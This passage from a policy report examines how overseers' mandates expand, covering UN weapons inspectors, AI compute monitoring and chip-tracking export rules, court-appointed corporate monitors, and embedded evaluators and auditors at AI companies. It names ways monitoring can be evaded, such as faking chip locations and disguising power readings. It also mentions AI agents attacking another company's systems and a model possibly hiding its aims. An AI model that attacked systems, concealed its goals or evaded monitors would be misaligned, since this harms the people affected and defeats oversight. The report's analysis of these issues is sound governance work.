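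For its latest report, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. This was the first investigation for which Syria let the team in, and it did so only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The Kafr Zeita attack was not on the team's original list, but adding it did not widen the mandate, because the 2018 decision covered any chemical weapons use in Syria that the fact-finders confirmed later.

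Russia has not accepted any of this, and its UN ambassador, Nebenzia, still called the OPCW's attribution team illegitimate after Assad's fall, in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*. He repeated the charge that OPCW officials had altered the fact-finders' report on Douma, citing former inspectors who worked on it. The attribution team investigated Douma itself for two years and reached its own conclusion, but that will not persuade anyone who distrusts the whole OPCW Secretariat.

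The OPCW's role may grow next in Ukraine. Outside Syria, the 2018 decision lets the OPCW give technical help to a state that requests it while investigating an attack on its own territory. In March 2026 the British representative Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed the Secretariat's promise to help Ukraine in this way. Ukraine published its findings in November and accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the convention forbids. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* then gave Britain's call for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible". Members would probably have to vote again to allow this, because an independent investigation goes beyond helping Ukraine with its own.

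Russia is poorly placed to win such a vote. On 24 November it again failed to regain the Executive Council seat it lost in 2023, receiving 46 votes to Estonia's 111 and Poland's 117, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Rivalry among an overseer's principals often restrains it, but much less when a large majority can outvote the objectors.

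### Listening in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a stronger mandate than either of these bodies. The Security Council created it in April 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and usually kept paying their salaries.

Iraq hid documents and equipment and moved them when inspectors approached, so UNSCOM adapted. The United States openly flew a spy plane to take photographs for it. From 1996, operatives also monitored Iraqi military radio during inspections to learn where Iraq was moving or hiding weapons. Scott Ritter, who ran intelligence-gathering for the inspectors, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that the operators recorded encrypted messages and sent them by satellite to Bahrain, and that the CIA decoded and interpreted them, then sent back the results.

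The arrangement helped the inspectors but also gave the CIA the messages. Some of the units that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help someone who wanted to find or overthrow him. American officials admitted in January 1999 that they had received intelligence through UNSCOM. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that the officials described the intelligence as a by-product of the inspections and denied any joint effort to bring Saddam down. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, also denied that his staff were spies. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, thought the evidence convincing, according to press extracts collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

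A more serious report followed in March. Citing American government employees and documents, Gellman (1999) wrote that US intelligence had placed agents and listening equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years without telling UNSCOM. The commission neither authorised this surveillance nor benefited from it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support the inspectors, but he would not say whether it had told them about the surveillance.

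The shared radio intercepts are a case of function creep. The secret channel went further, because American agents used the inspections as cover for work that was never part of them. Nobody changed UNSCOM's mandate in either case.

The inspectors had already left Iraq when the newspaper reports appeared. They withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, after months of Iraqi obstruction. But the reports made it much harder to send the same body back. The Arms Control Association judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. A UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*).

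The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the UN and were paid from Iraq's oil money in the Oil-for-Food account rather than by their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that inspectors should not pass information back. Iraq nevertheless kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, and the American-led invasion cut its work short four months later. The reforms probably made the inspectors more independent, but they could not quickly restore Iraq's trust, which Iraq may never have been willing to give.

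### Could inspectors do the job without adapting?

Defenders of wider mandates reply that verification has no value if inspectors cannot adapt. Iraq's declared uranium was in order while its engineers built a weapons programme next door. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents in 2013, and all the chemicals it handed over were later destroyed. But in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Inspectors who can check only declared items may do harm, because their clean reports reassure neighbouring countries.

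That is a good argument for new methods and wider access when the old ones have failed. It supports the Additional Protocol better than the OPCW vote, because the OPCW's fact-finders could already establish that someone had used chlorine. The case for naming the attacker is that anonymity makes the next attack easier. That may well be true, but it is an argument about deterrence rather than accurate verification.

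The way a mandate widens also affects what inspectors can do afterwards. When each state must consent, as with the protocol, the states that cause the most concern can stay out or leave. A majority vote removes the need for every state's consent, but a state that loses the vote can still keep inspectors out, as Syria did with the attribution team for more than five years. UNSCOM needed no new treaty or vote to start intercepting radio messages, but it relied on American codebreakers, which gave Washington access to material that the inspectors could not control.

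Iran now makes a similar accusation before any inspection has taken place. Gharibabadi said the agency's request to visit the bombed sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. He offered no evidence, and the agency has its own obvious reason to look for the missing uranium. But inspectors who searched the tunnels would have to describe the damage to explain what they could and couldn't count, and the United States sits on the Board that would read their report.

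## How could a monitor of AI compute come to control more than compute?

A monitor of AI compute would begin by counting something that is hard to make, as nuclear inspectors do. AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the calculations done on them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips.

The monitor could use sales records to see who bought chips, and location checks to see whether the chips stayed where the buyer said they would. It could also track a data centre's power supply, which limits how many chips the centre can run. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so their customer lists show who uses chips without owning any. The monitor could also track the size of a training run, the long calculation that produces a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or multiplication.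 At a realistic speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a month to do 10^26 FLOP.

Governments care about amounts of compute because they give a rough idea of what a model may be able to do. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium can go into a bomb, but a chip may be training a dangerous model or choosing advertisements. Much of the pressure on a compute monitor to widen its role would come from this uncertainty about how chips are being used.

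### What existed by December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for companies that make such models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and as a last resort order the company to withdraw it from the market. Compute only helps decide which models these powers cover. It won't be scope creep if the Commission asks for source code, because it has had that power from the start.

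A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The United States still has export controls, under which the Commerce Department licenses foreign sales of advanced chips and blocks many sales to China.

Congress was also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. A House committee had approved a light version of the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에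 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it accepted some existing business practices as security measures.

An international agency with a right to enter data centres is still a proposal, and so are tamper-proof chips that report what they are running or block it.

### What could a monitor verify?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, asked which agreements between states could be checked. It made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers would be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms might quickly reduce the compute needed, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to cover that work too.

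| Example agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
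| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fifth row matters most for a compute monitor. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power lines, but they can't show what the chips inside are calculating, so the state being checked has to cooperate. One scheme in the study would put simple verification devices in data centres and send sensitive material to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. The "yes" in the last column is a forecast, and it depends on people building and installing this equipment.

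In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) catalogue methods for locating chips, ruling out a large training run, and checking that tests of a model are genuine. They assume that the cheat would be a well-funded government. They think many agreements could be verified with enough political will, although most of the technical methods need years of research first. Until then, they say, greater access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately.

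That is encouraging for anyone who needs an agreement soon, but it also suggests that a monitor whose equipment arrives late or fails will have a good argument for seeing more of what its hosts do.

### From counting chips to stopping a run

No monitor has taken all the steps that follow, though American export controls already include some of them. The sequence is an inference from the weaknesses of each method.

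If an agency only records who buys chips, its records become wrong as soon as a buyer secretly resells them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how shell companies import chips legally into countries such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The agency therefore has a reason to check where the chips are now.

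A monitor could check where chips are by sending inspectors or by timing the chips' replies to a signal. A server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore, which lies across a narrow strait. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

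A forbidden customer can still use a chip that is in a permitted location. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how this happened. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not mention renting. Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia, and Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared to be free to rent time on them.

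The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended them to rented chips in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted customers more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this amount equals about 750 H100 chips. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting its rental among them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that already has its chips can also need permission if it starts serving a restricted customer.

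The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and it does serve their original purpose, since a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them. But it also clearly widens the bureau's role. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules. The bureau had also lobbied for a law that would let it regulate remote access, which Congress has not passed. It now maintains that the words "for an entity" had covered rented compute since 2023. Australian officials stretched their tax number scheme in a similar way, through the definition of "taxation law".

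The push seems to have come largely from above the bureau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Congress may grant clearer authority after the fact, as the IMF's members did for loan conditions in 1969. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House has added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence package.

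A monitor that knows who a customer is may still not know what the customer uses the compute for. The November rule already depends on that use, because it exempts systems that only recommend products or content. An exporter has to report that it is relying on the exemption, and the bureau would need some way to tell whether the customer was recommending products or training a chatbot.

Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to find out what chips are being used for. The operator could keep a register of everything its chips do, and the monitor could check it for gaps. Power readings might help to tell one kind of work from another, but a government that wanted to cheat could probably disguise them. A monitor that relied on these readings would have a reason to ask to see the code, because even a brief look would teach it what honest work looks like in the readings and help it classify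 later work more accurately.

A monitor with access to code or data could rerun parts of the declared work in a trusted data centre and compare the results. A secure processor beside each chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory. These checks could show that a company had told the truth about a training run, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. To find that out, the monitor would have to test the model itself, and the tests might come too late because a finished model can be copied quickly.

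A monitor in that position would have a reason to want training runs approved before they start. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could control which other chips a chip may communicate with, so similar equipment could report a large run or prevent one. Neither the EU nor the United States requires permission for individual training runs, but American officials do grant or refuse licences for chips and, since November, for some of the ways data centres use them.

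A monitor's scope can also stop growing early or shrink. Engineers could limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join a large training run. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could verify this limit without seeing any code, although they would need access to the building.

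The November rule narrowed American controls too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that it removed a worldwide licence requirement and a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced, so removing them had less practical effect than the November rule's text suggests.

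Congress may decide in advance how far a monitor's mandate can expand. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, says the Commerce Department would have a year to study further measures, including checks on what chips are running. It could then require those it found appropriate within two years. If that clause is in the final Act, the department could move from locating chips to checking what they run without another vote in Congress. The Act would already permit this, but chip buyers who thought they had accepted only a location check might still see it as an expansion of the mandate.

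### The falling threshold

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer calculations. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of nearly three each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, equivalent to annual factors of about 5.3 to 1.8. A sixfold annual fall would be slightly faster than that range. Some of the same researchers later used a wider range of tests and found faster progress. Both estimates describe past progress, which may not continue at the same rate.

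If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

The table applies this to a model that first needed 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum. The last column shows how much of a year's chip time the operator of a data centre with 5,000 such chips must account for before a monitor can be sure that no such run is hidden in the rest.

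| Rate and time elapsed | Compute needed | Time on 750 chips | Chip time to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | None, because the centre is too small |
| 3 times a year, after 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 months | 82% |
| 3 times a year, after 4 years | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7 weeks | 98% |
| 6 times a year, after 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 weeks | 96% |
| 6 times a year, after 4 years | 7.7 × 10^22 | 3 days | 99.9% |

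At first, the monitor can ignore a data centre of this size unless the centre works together with others. Four years later, the monitor must inspect nearly everything the centre does, and many smaller centres as well. A monitor watching for a particular capability has to lower its threshold and cover many more companies, universities and perhaps individuals. Newer chips make this worse because each does more calculations per second.

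The monitor could test models directly instead. That would spare small users who train harmless systems, but the monitor would need more access to each model it examines. The EU's mandate allows both responses. The Commission may change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it may designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

A monitor could also decide to follow only the most advanced models, keeping its threshold where it is or even raising it as companies build larger ones. Capabilities that once worried governments would then spread unmonitored. That might be acceptable if defences had improved in the meantime, as they do against old computer viruses, but it would be a poor way to watch for models that could help people make biological weapons.

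Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of a model's abilities, because companies can improve a model after its main training run or let it calculate for longer before it answers. Scher and Thiergart say international rules may eventually have to cover these stages too. Monitoring every running copy of a model would be a much larger task than finding the few runs that produced it.

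### What chipmakers and other critics fear

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia then announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, install its own tracking software. The date comes from Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also planned physical checks, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

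The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical, but it doesn't show that tracking works against someone determined to evade it. Customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia have a reason not to tamper with the software, but a smuggler who has already sold the chips doesn't. The arrangement also gives Nvidia more information about its customers' operations. The company has not said what will happen to customers who refuse.

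Chipmakers also worry that buyers will choose chips that don't report to Washington. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks would help sales. It argues that officials could approve more exports if they no longer had to choose between restricting them broadly and tolerating smuggling. That is plausible, but officials are not obliged to approve more. In November they added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places that need a licence for advanced chips, two weeks before Nvidia announced its new tracking requirement.

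The new licence rule also shows why governments outside the leading powers might object. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports to the bureau each month, so a Malaysian company may have to wait for a licence when an American competitor nearby does not. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions among the possible consequences, so a compute rule could affect a country's trade in other goods.

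Scher and Thiergart observe that concentrating compute in fewer countries, for example through export controls, makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part. A government outside that group could reasonably conclude that the system was easier to run because it had been left out. Participating countries could offer it something in return, such as shared chips or pooled resources. Harack and colleagues find that states could already verify such agreements, provided the supplying country trusted the recipients enough, but the countries with the fewest chips may also be the ones that others trust least with them.

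Civil-liberties objections concern surveillance. The Center for AI Safety maintains that location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That answer is fairly strong for a check that locates a chip in a commercial data centre to within 20 miles, but weaker for the later steps. The November rule already expects data centres to find out who owns their customers, and a register of everything their chips do could reveal a drug company's research or a newspaper's investigation. Cryptography may hide some of this from the monitor.

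If the threshold fell as the table suggests, the monitor would observe more users, most of whom would have nothing to do with the original danger. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their mechanisms would also work for domestic regulation, which they count as an advantage because early research would be useful even without a treaty. A civil-liberties lawyer might see a risk of function creep, because domestic police could later use equipment installed to reassure a foreign government.

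### How a compute monitor differs from a receiver

A poor harvest or a civil war could push a customs receiver to seek new powers, because the receiver had bondholders to pay. A compute monitor doesn't have that reason to expand. But the receiver's work was due to end once the debt was repaid, while monitoring AI chips has no such end point.

The hosts are also far stronger than Egypt, which could not keep out British warships. No monitor could force its way into an American or Chinese data centre. Under a treaty between the two countries, each would be both host and principal, and each could end the arrangement by refusing the monitor access. Companies have political power too. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed an export measure from the defence bill, although its lobbying was less successful in 2026.

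The comparison with a receivership works better for Malaysia or Brazil. American officials control access to chips that these countries cannot easily replace, much as European creditors controlled access to loans. The Malaysian and Brazilian governments can reject American conditions, but they may lose a data-centre industry if they do.

A compute monitor differs from all the older overseers because the technology it watches changes fast. A clerk who collected the Ottoman salt tax in 1881 could do much the same job in 1914, and no cheaper way of making salt made the OPDA's mandate obsolete. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, a monitor that still watched only for training runs above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would miss developers who matched the big models of 2026 with about one eightieth of the compute.

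## Could auditors of AI companies and custodians of AI money widen their role?

A compute monitor would mostly watch AI companies through their chips. Other overseers would work inside the companies and check how they build and test their models. Courts and prosecutors have long used similar overseers, called corporate monitors. After a company breaks the law, a court or prosecutor places an outsider in it to report on whether it is reforming, and the company pays for the work.

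### The monitor at Apple

In 2013 a federal judge in New York, Denise Cote, found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. The Justice Department and the states suing Apple wanted a monitor for ten years, with authority over its compliance with the whole judgment, according to the district court's opinion in *United States v. Apple*. Cote ordered a narrower monitorship of two years, which she could extend. The monitor would review Apple's antitrust policies and training and judge whether, as they stood 90 days after his appointment, they were "reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations of the antitrust laws".

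Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer who had monitored other companies. *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes his dispute with Apple. Bromwich asked to interview Apple's directors within six days of his appointment. Apple objected that the policies he was supposed to judge did not exist yet. He replied that private conversations with Cote gave him the impression that he should "get off to a fast start". When Apple's outside lawyers resisted, he wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and the board, urging them to deal with him directly. He told one director that his role required him to "crawl into a company". Apple complained that he wanted interviews unrelated to the compliance programme and that he claimed authority to review the company's "tone" and "culture".

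Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15 per cent administrative fee, plus $1,025 an hour for a lawyer with the antitrust expertise he lacked. He billed $138,432 for the first two weeks. Apple had to pay, but the Justice Department and the states approved the terms. The appeal judges noted that Apple saw the hourly rate as an incentive to start early, add interviews, and widen and prolong the role. They called the arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances", but made no finding that money had motivated Bromwich.

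Apple was partly to blame. In a court filing, the US Department of Justice accused the company of delaying interviews and documents almost from the start. Judge Jesse Furman, who agreed with the appeal ruling, added that Cote's order had given Apple a quick way to object, first to the plaintiffs and then to her, and that Apple had largely ignored it. When complaints did reach Cote, she confirmed that Apple's staff could have lawyers present and sent the fee dispute to mediation, where the rate fell to $1,000. She also dropped her plan for private monthly briefings with the monitor. Part of the trouble was that the organizations Bromwich had monitored before had all agreed to it, and he expected the same welcome at Apple, which was still appealing against the judgment.

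The appeals court settled the limits in February 2014, less than four months after his appointment. Bromwich could assess whether Apple's compliance programmes were suitable and how it explained them to staff, but not investigate whether staff were obeying antitrust law. He could demand documents and interviews only for the permitted task. In May 2015 the court refused to disqualify him. It also declined to decide whether Cote had let his role expand, because the narrow reading now bound everyone. Cote (2015) records in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al* that Bromwich delivered his fourth report that October. The Justice Department advised against an extension, and the monitorship ended the same month.

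The role of Apple's monitor had begun to widen through practice, and a court stopped it. But Apple could afford the lawsuit. A smaller company might have accepted the extra interviews, especially if it had agreed to a monitor to avoid prosecution. The case is also well known because Apple fought, so it is weak evidence of how often monitors overreach.

### When the company chooses its overseer

Many critics of private auditing worry about the opposite problem, that an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had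 other people recheck some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

Apple also paid its monitor, Bromwich, but it could neither choose him nor set his fee, and nobody accused him of being too lenient. Payment by a company gives an overseer a reason to be lenient only if the company also controls the next appointment. If somebody else controls it and the overseer bills by the hour, the overseer has an incentive to do more work.

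The Justice Department has since tried to limit the second problem. Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, set new rules in his *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025). According to Mondaq, prosecutors should impose a monitor only on a company that can't be expected to prevent further misconduct without one, and should tailor the mandate to minimise expense, burden and disruption. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists among the main changes limits on costs and budgets, and regular meetings between the company, the monitor and the prosecutors. The department also began reviewing every existing monitorship to see whether it was still needed.

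These rules address much of what Apple complained about, although they apply to criminal cases and Apple's was civil. With a budget, a monitor has to justify each new line of inquiry to someone else, but a company with something to hide can also use the budget as a respectable reason to call an inquiry too expensive. The review of existing monitorships shows how easily a principal whose priorities change can shrink an overseer's role.

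### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, responded in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a plan to slow the development of AI. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended).

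Almost every term in that mandate could be read broadly. A "safety practice" might be a test for biological weapons knowledge or a decision about how many people to hire for the security team. An "incident" might be a break-in or a model lying to a tester. "Employee-like" sets no clear limit either, because employees see very different things depending on their jobs.

OpenAI's promise was shorter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. In that statement, Altman committed OpenAI to a kind of access but did not specify what the evaluators are for.

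Anthropic disclosed many of the details on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

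Those terms came after hard bargaining. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The two companies also choose their own evaluators.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. At the first, evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. At the second, they learn more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the third, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access. An overseer's role can therefore be widened by amendment, but Anthropic controls whether that happens.

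Money is less of a problem here than at Apple or in Gujarat. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR's staff still rely on the company for their desks and their access to its systems. An evaluator who expects to lose that access after a harsh report might soften the report, even if Anthropic pays them nothing.

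For now, the team is also probably too small to take over Anthropic's decisions. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures built up over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

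But a team that can't keep up will probably ask for more people, and a team with better access may ask for more of it. For example, METR might suspect that a training method has taught a model to hide its aims, but be unable to test this without knowing the model's architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic says the company will generally try to share even that when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. This sensible exception is also the most obvious way for METR's access to grow.

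### From checking practices to checking speed

Amodei's plan already gave the evaluators a second job. He called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and in November he proposed writing both embedded evaluators and slowdowns into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without people.

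Someone would have to check whether a company was obeying a speed limit, and the evaluators would already be on site. They might need to know how much research the company's models were doing, how much computing power the company gave them and when it planned its next training run. Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets. An evaluator who came to check safety tests would then be examining the company's commercial plans, though still for safety reasons.

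A law would also change whom the evaluators work for. Anthropic is currently both the host and, in effect, the principal, since it wrote the terms and chose METR. If Congress required evaluators, the government could set their tasks and perhaps their fees, and the company could no longer keep them on the first level.

The Decoder describes another proposal by Amodei, under which qualified third parties would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Formally, the testers would still only test and report. But if the agency had few experts of its own and usually followed their advice, the testers would have close to a veto over releases.

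Some critics would welcome a stronger role for evaluators. An evaluator who verifies that a company keeps its commitments has no duty to ask whether those commitments are good enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". If that is right, an evaluator who kept strictly to the mandate could miss the main danger even after confirming that the company had kept every commitment.

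### Controls that work "as intended"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

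The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so if it designs a weak filter for questions about chemical weapons and the filter works as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended. The appeals court gave Bromwich a similar job when it let him examine Apple's compliance programme but not whether Apple's staff were complying.

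That narrow reading may not last if there is an accident. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers a month after a clean audit, the public will want to know why the auditor didn't test the model. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar question after Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991. The text allows a wider reading, since it also commits companies to ensuring that their models don't hack other systems. It covers dangers in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so the companies or their auditors could add further subjects without amending it.

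Nobody outside the companies can yet force such a change. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help define the audits they undergo. The text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Congress could then give auditors a much larger task, and the companies would already have accepted the principle of being audited.

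Until then, weak audits seem a greater risk than intrusive ones. A company that picks its own auditor can pick a cheap or friendly one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, November 2026) calls for rules on the accord's auditors and argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The writer has a commercial interest in such rules, but the Gujarat experiment suggests the worry is sound.

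Illinois's SB 315, one of several state bills that Anthropic backed, provides for annual audits. Each audit gives the auditor a chance to add questions, which easily become routine by the next one. A company that can choose its auditor also gets a yearly chance to replace one it finds difficult. If the auditor checks the company against its own safety plan, the company can narrow the audit by promising less, whereas legislators can widen a standard set by state law for every company at once.

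### The attorneys general and OpenAI's foundation

Overseers of AI money have less of a record. The nearest example is the supervision of OpenAI by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are responsible under state law for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI began as a non-profit and had to satisfy them to complete its restructuring in October 2025. Its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received about 26 per cent of it, then worth roughly $130 billion.

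They obtained several conditions before agreeing not to object. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in how the company is governed. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state.

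An attorney general who protects a charity's money would normally check its accounts and ask whether anyone had sold its property too cheaply. Most of the property of OpenAI's charity is a share in an AI company, and the charity's purpose concerns the effects of AI. A badly tested model could damage both, so the attorneys general could argue, without stretching charity law very far, that they need to know how OpenAI tests its models. The phrases "safety and security" and "significant changes" give them further grounds to ask questions. They work for the states, so they don't need OpenAI's goodwill to keep their jobs.

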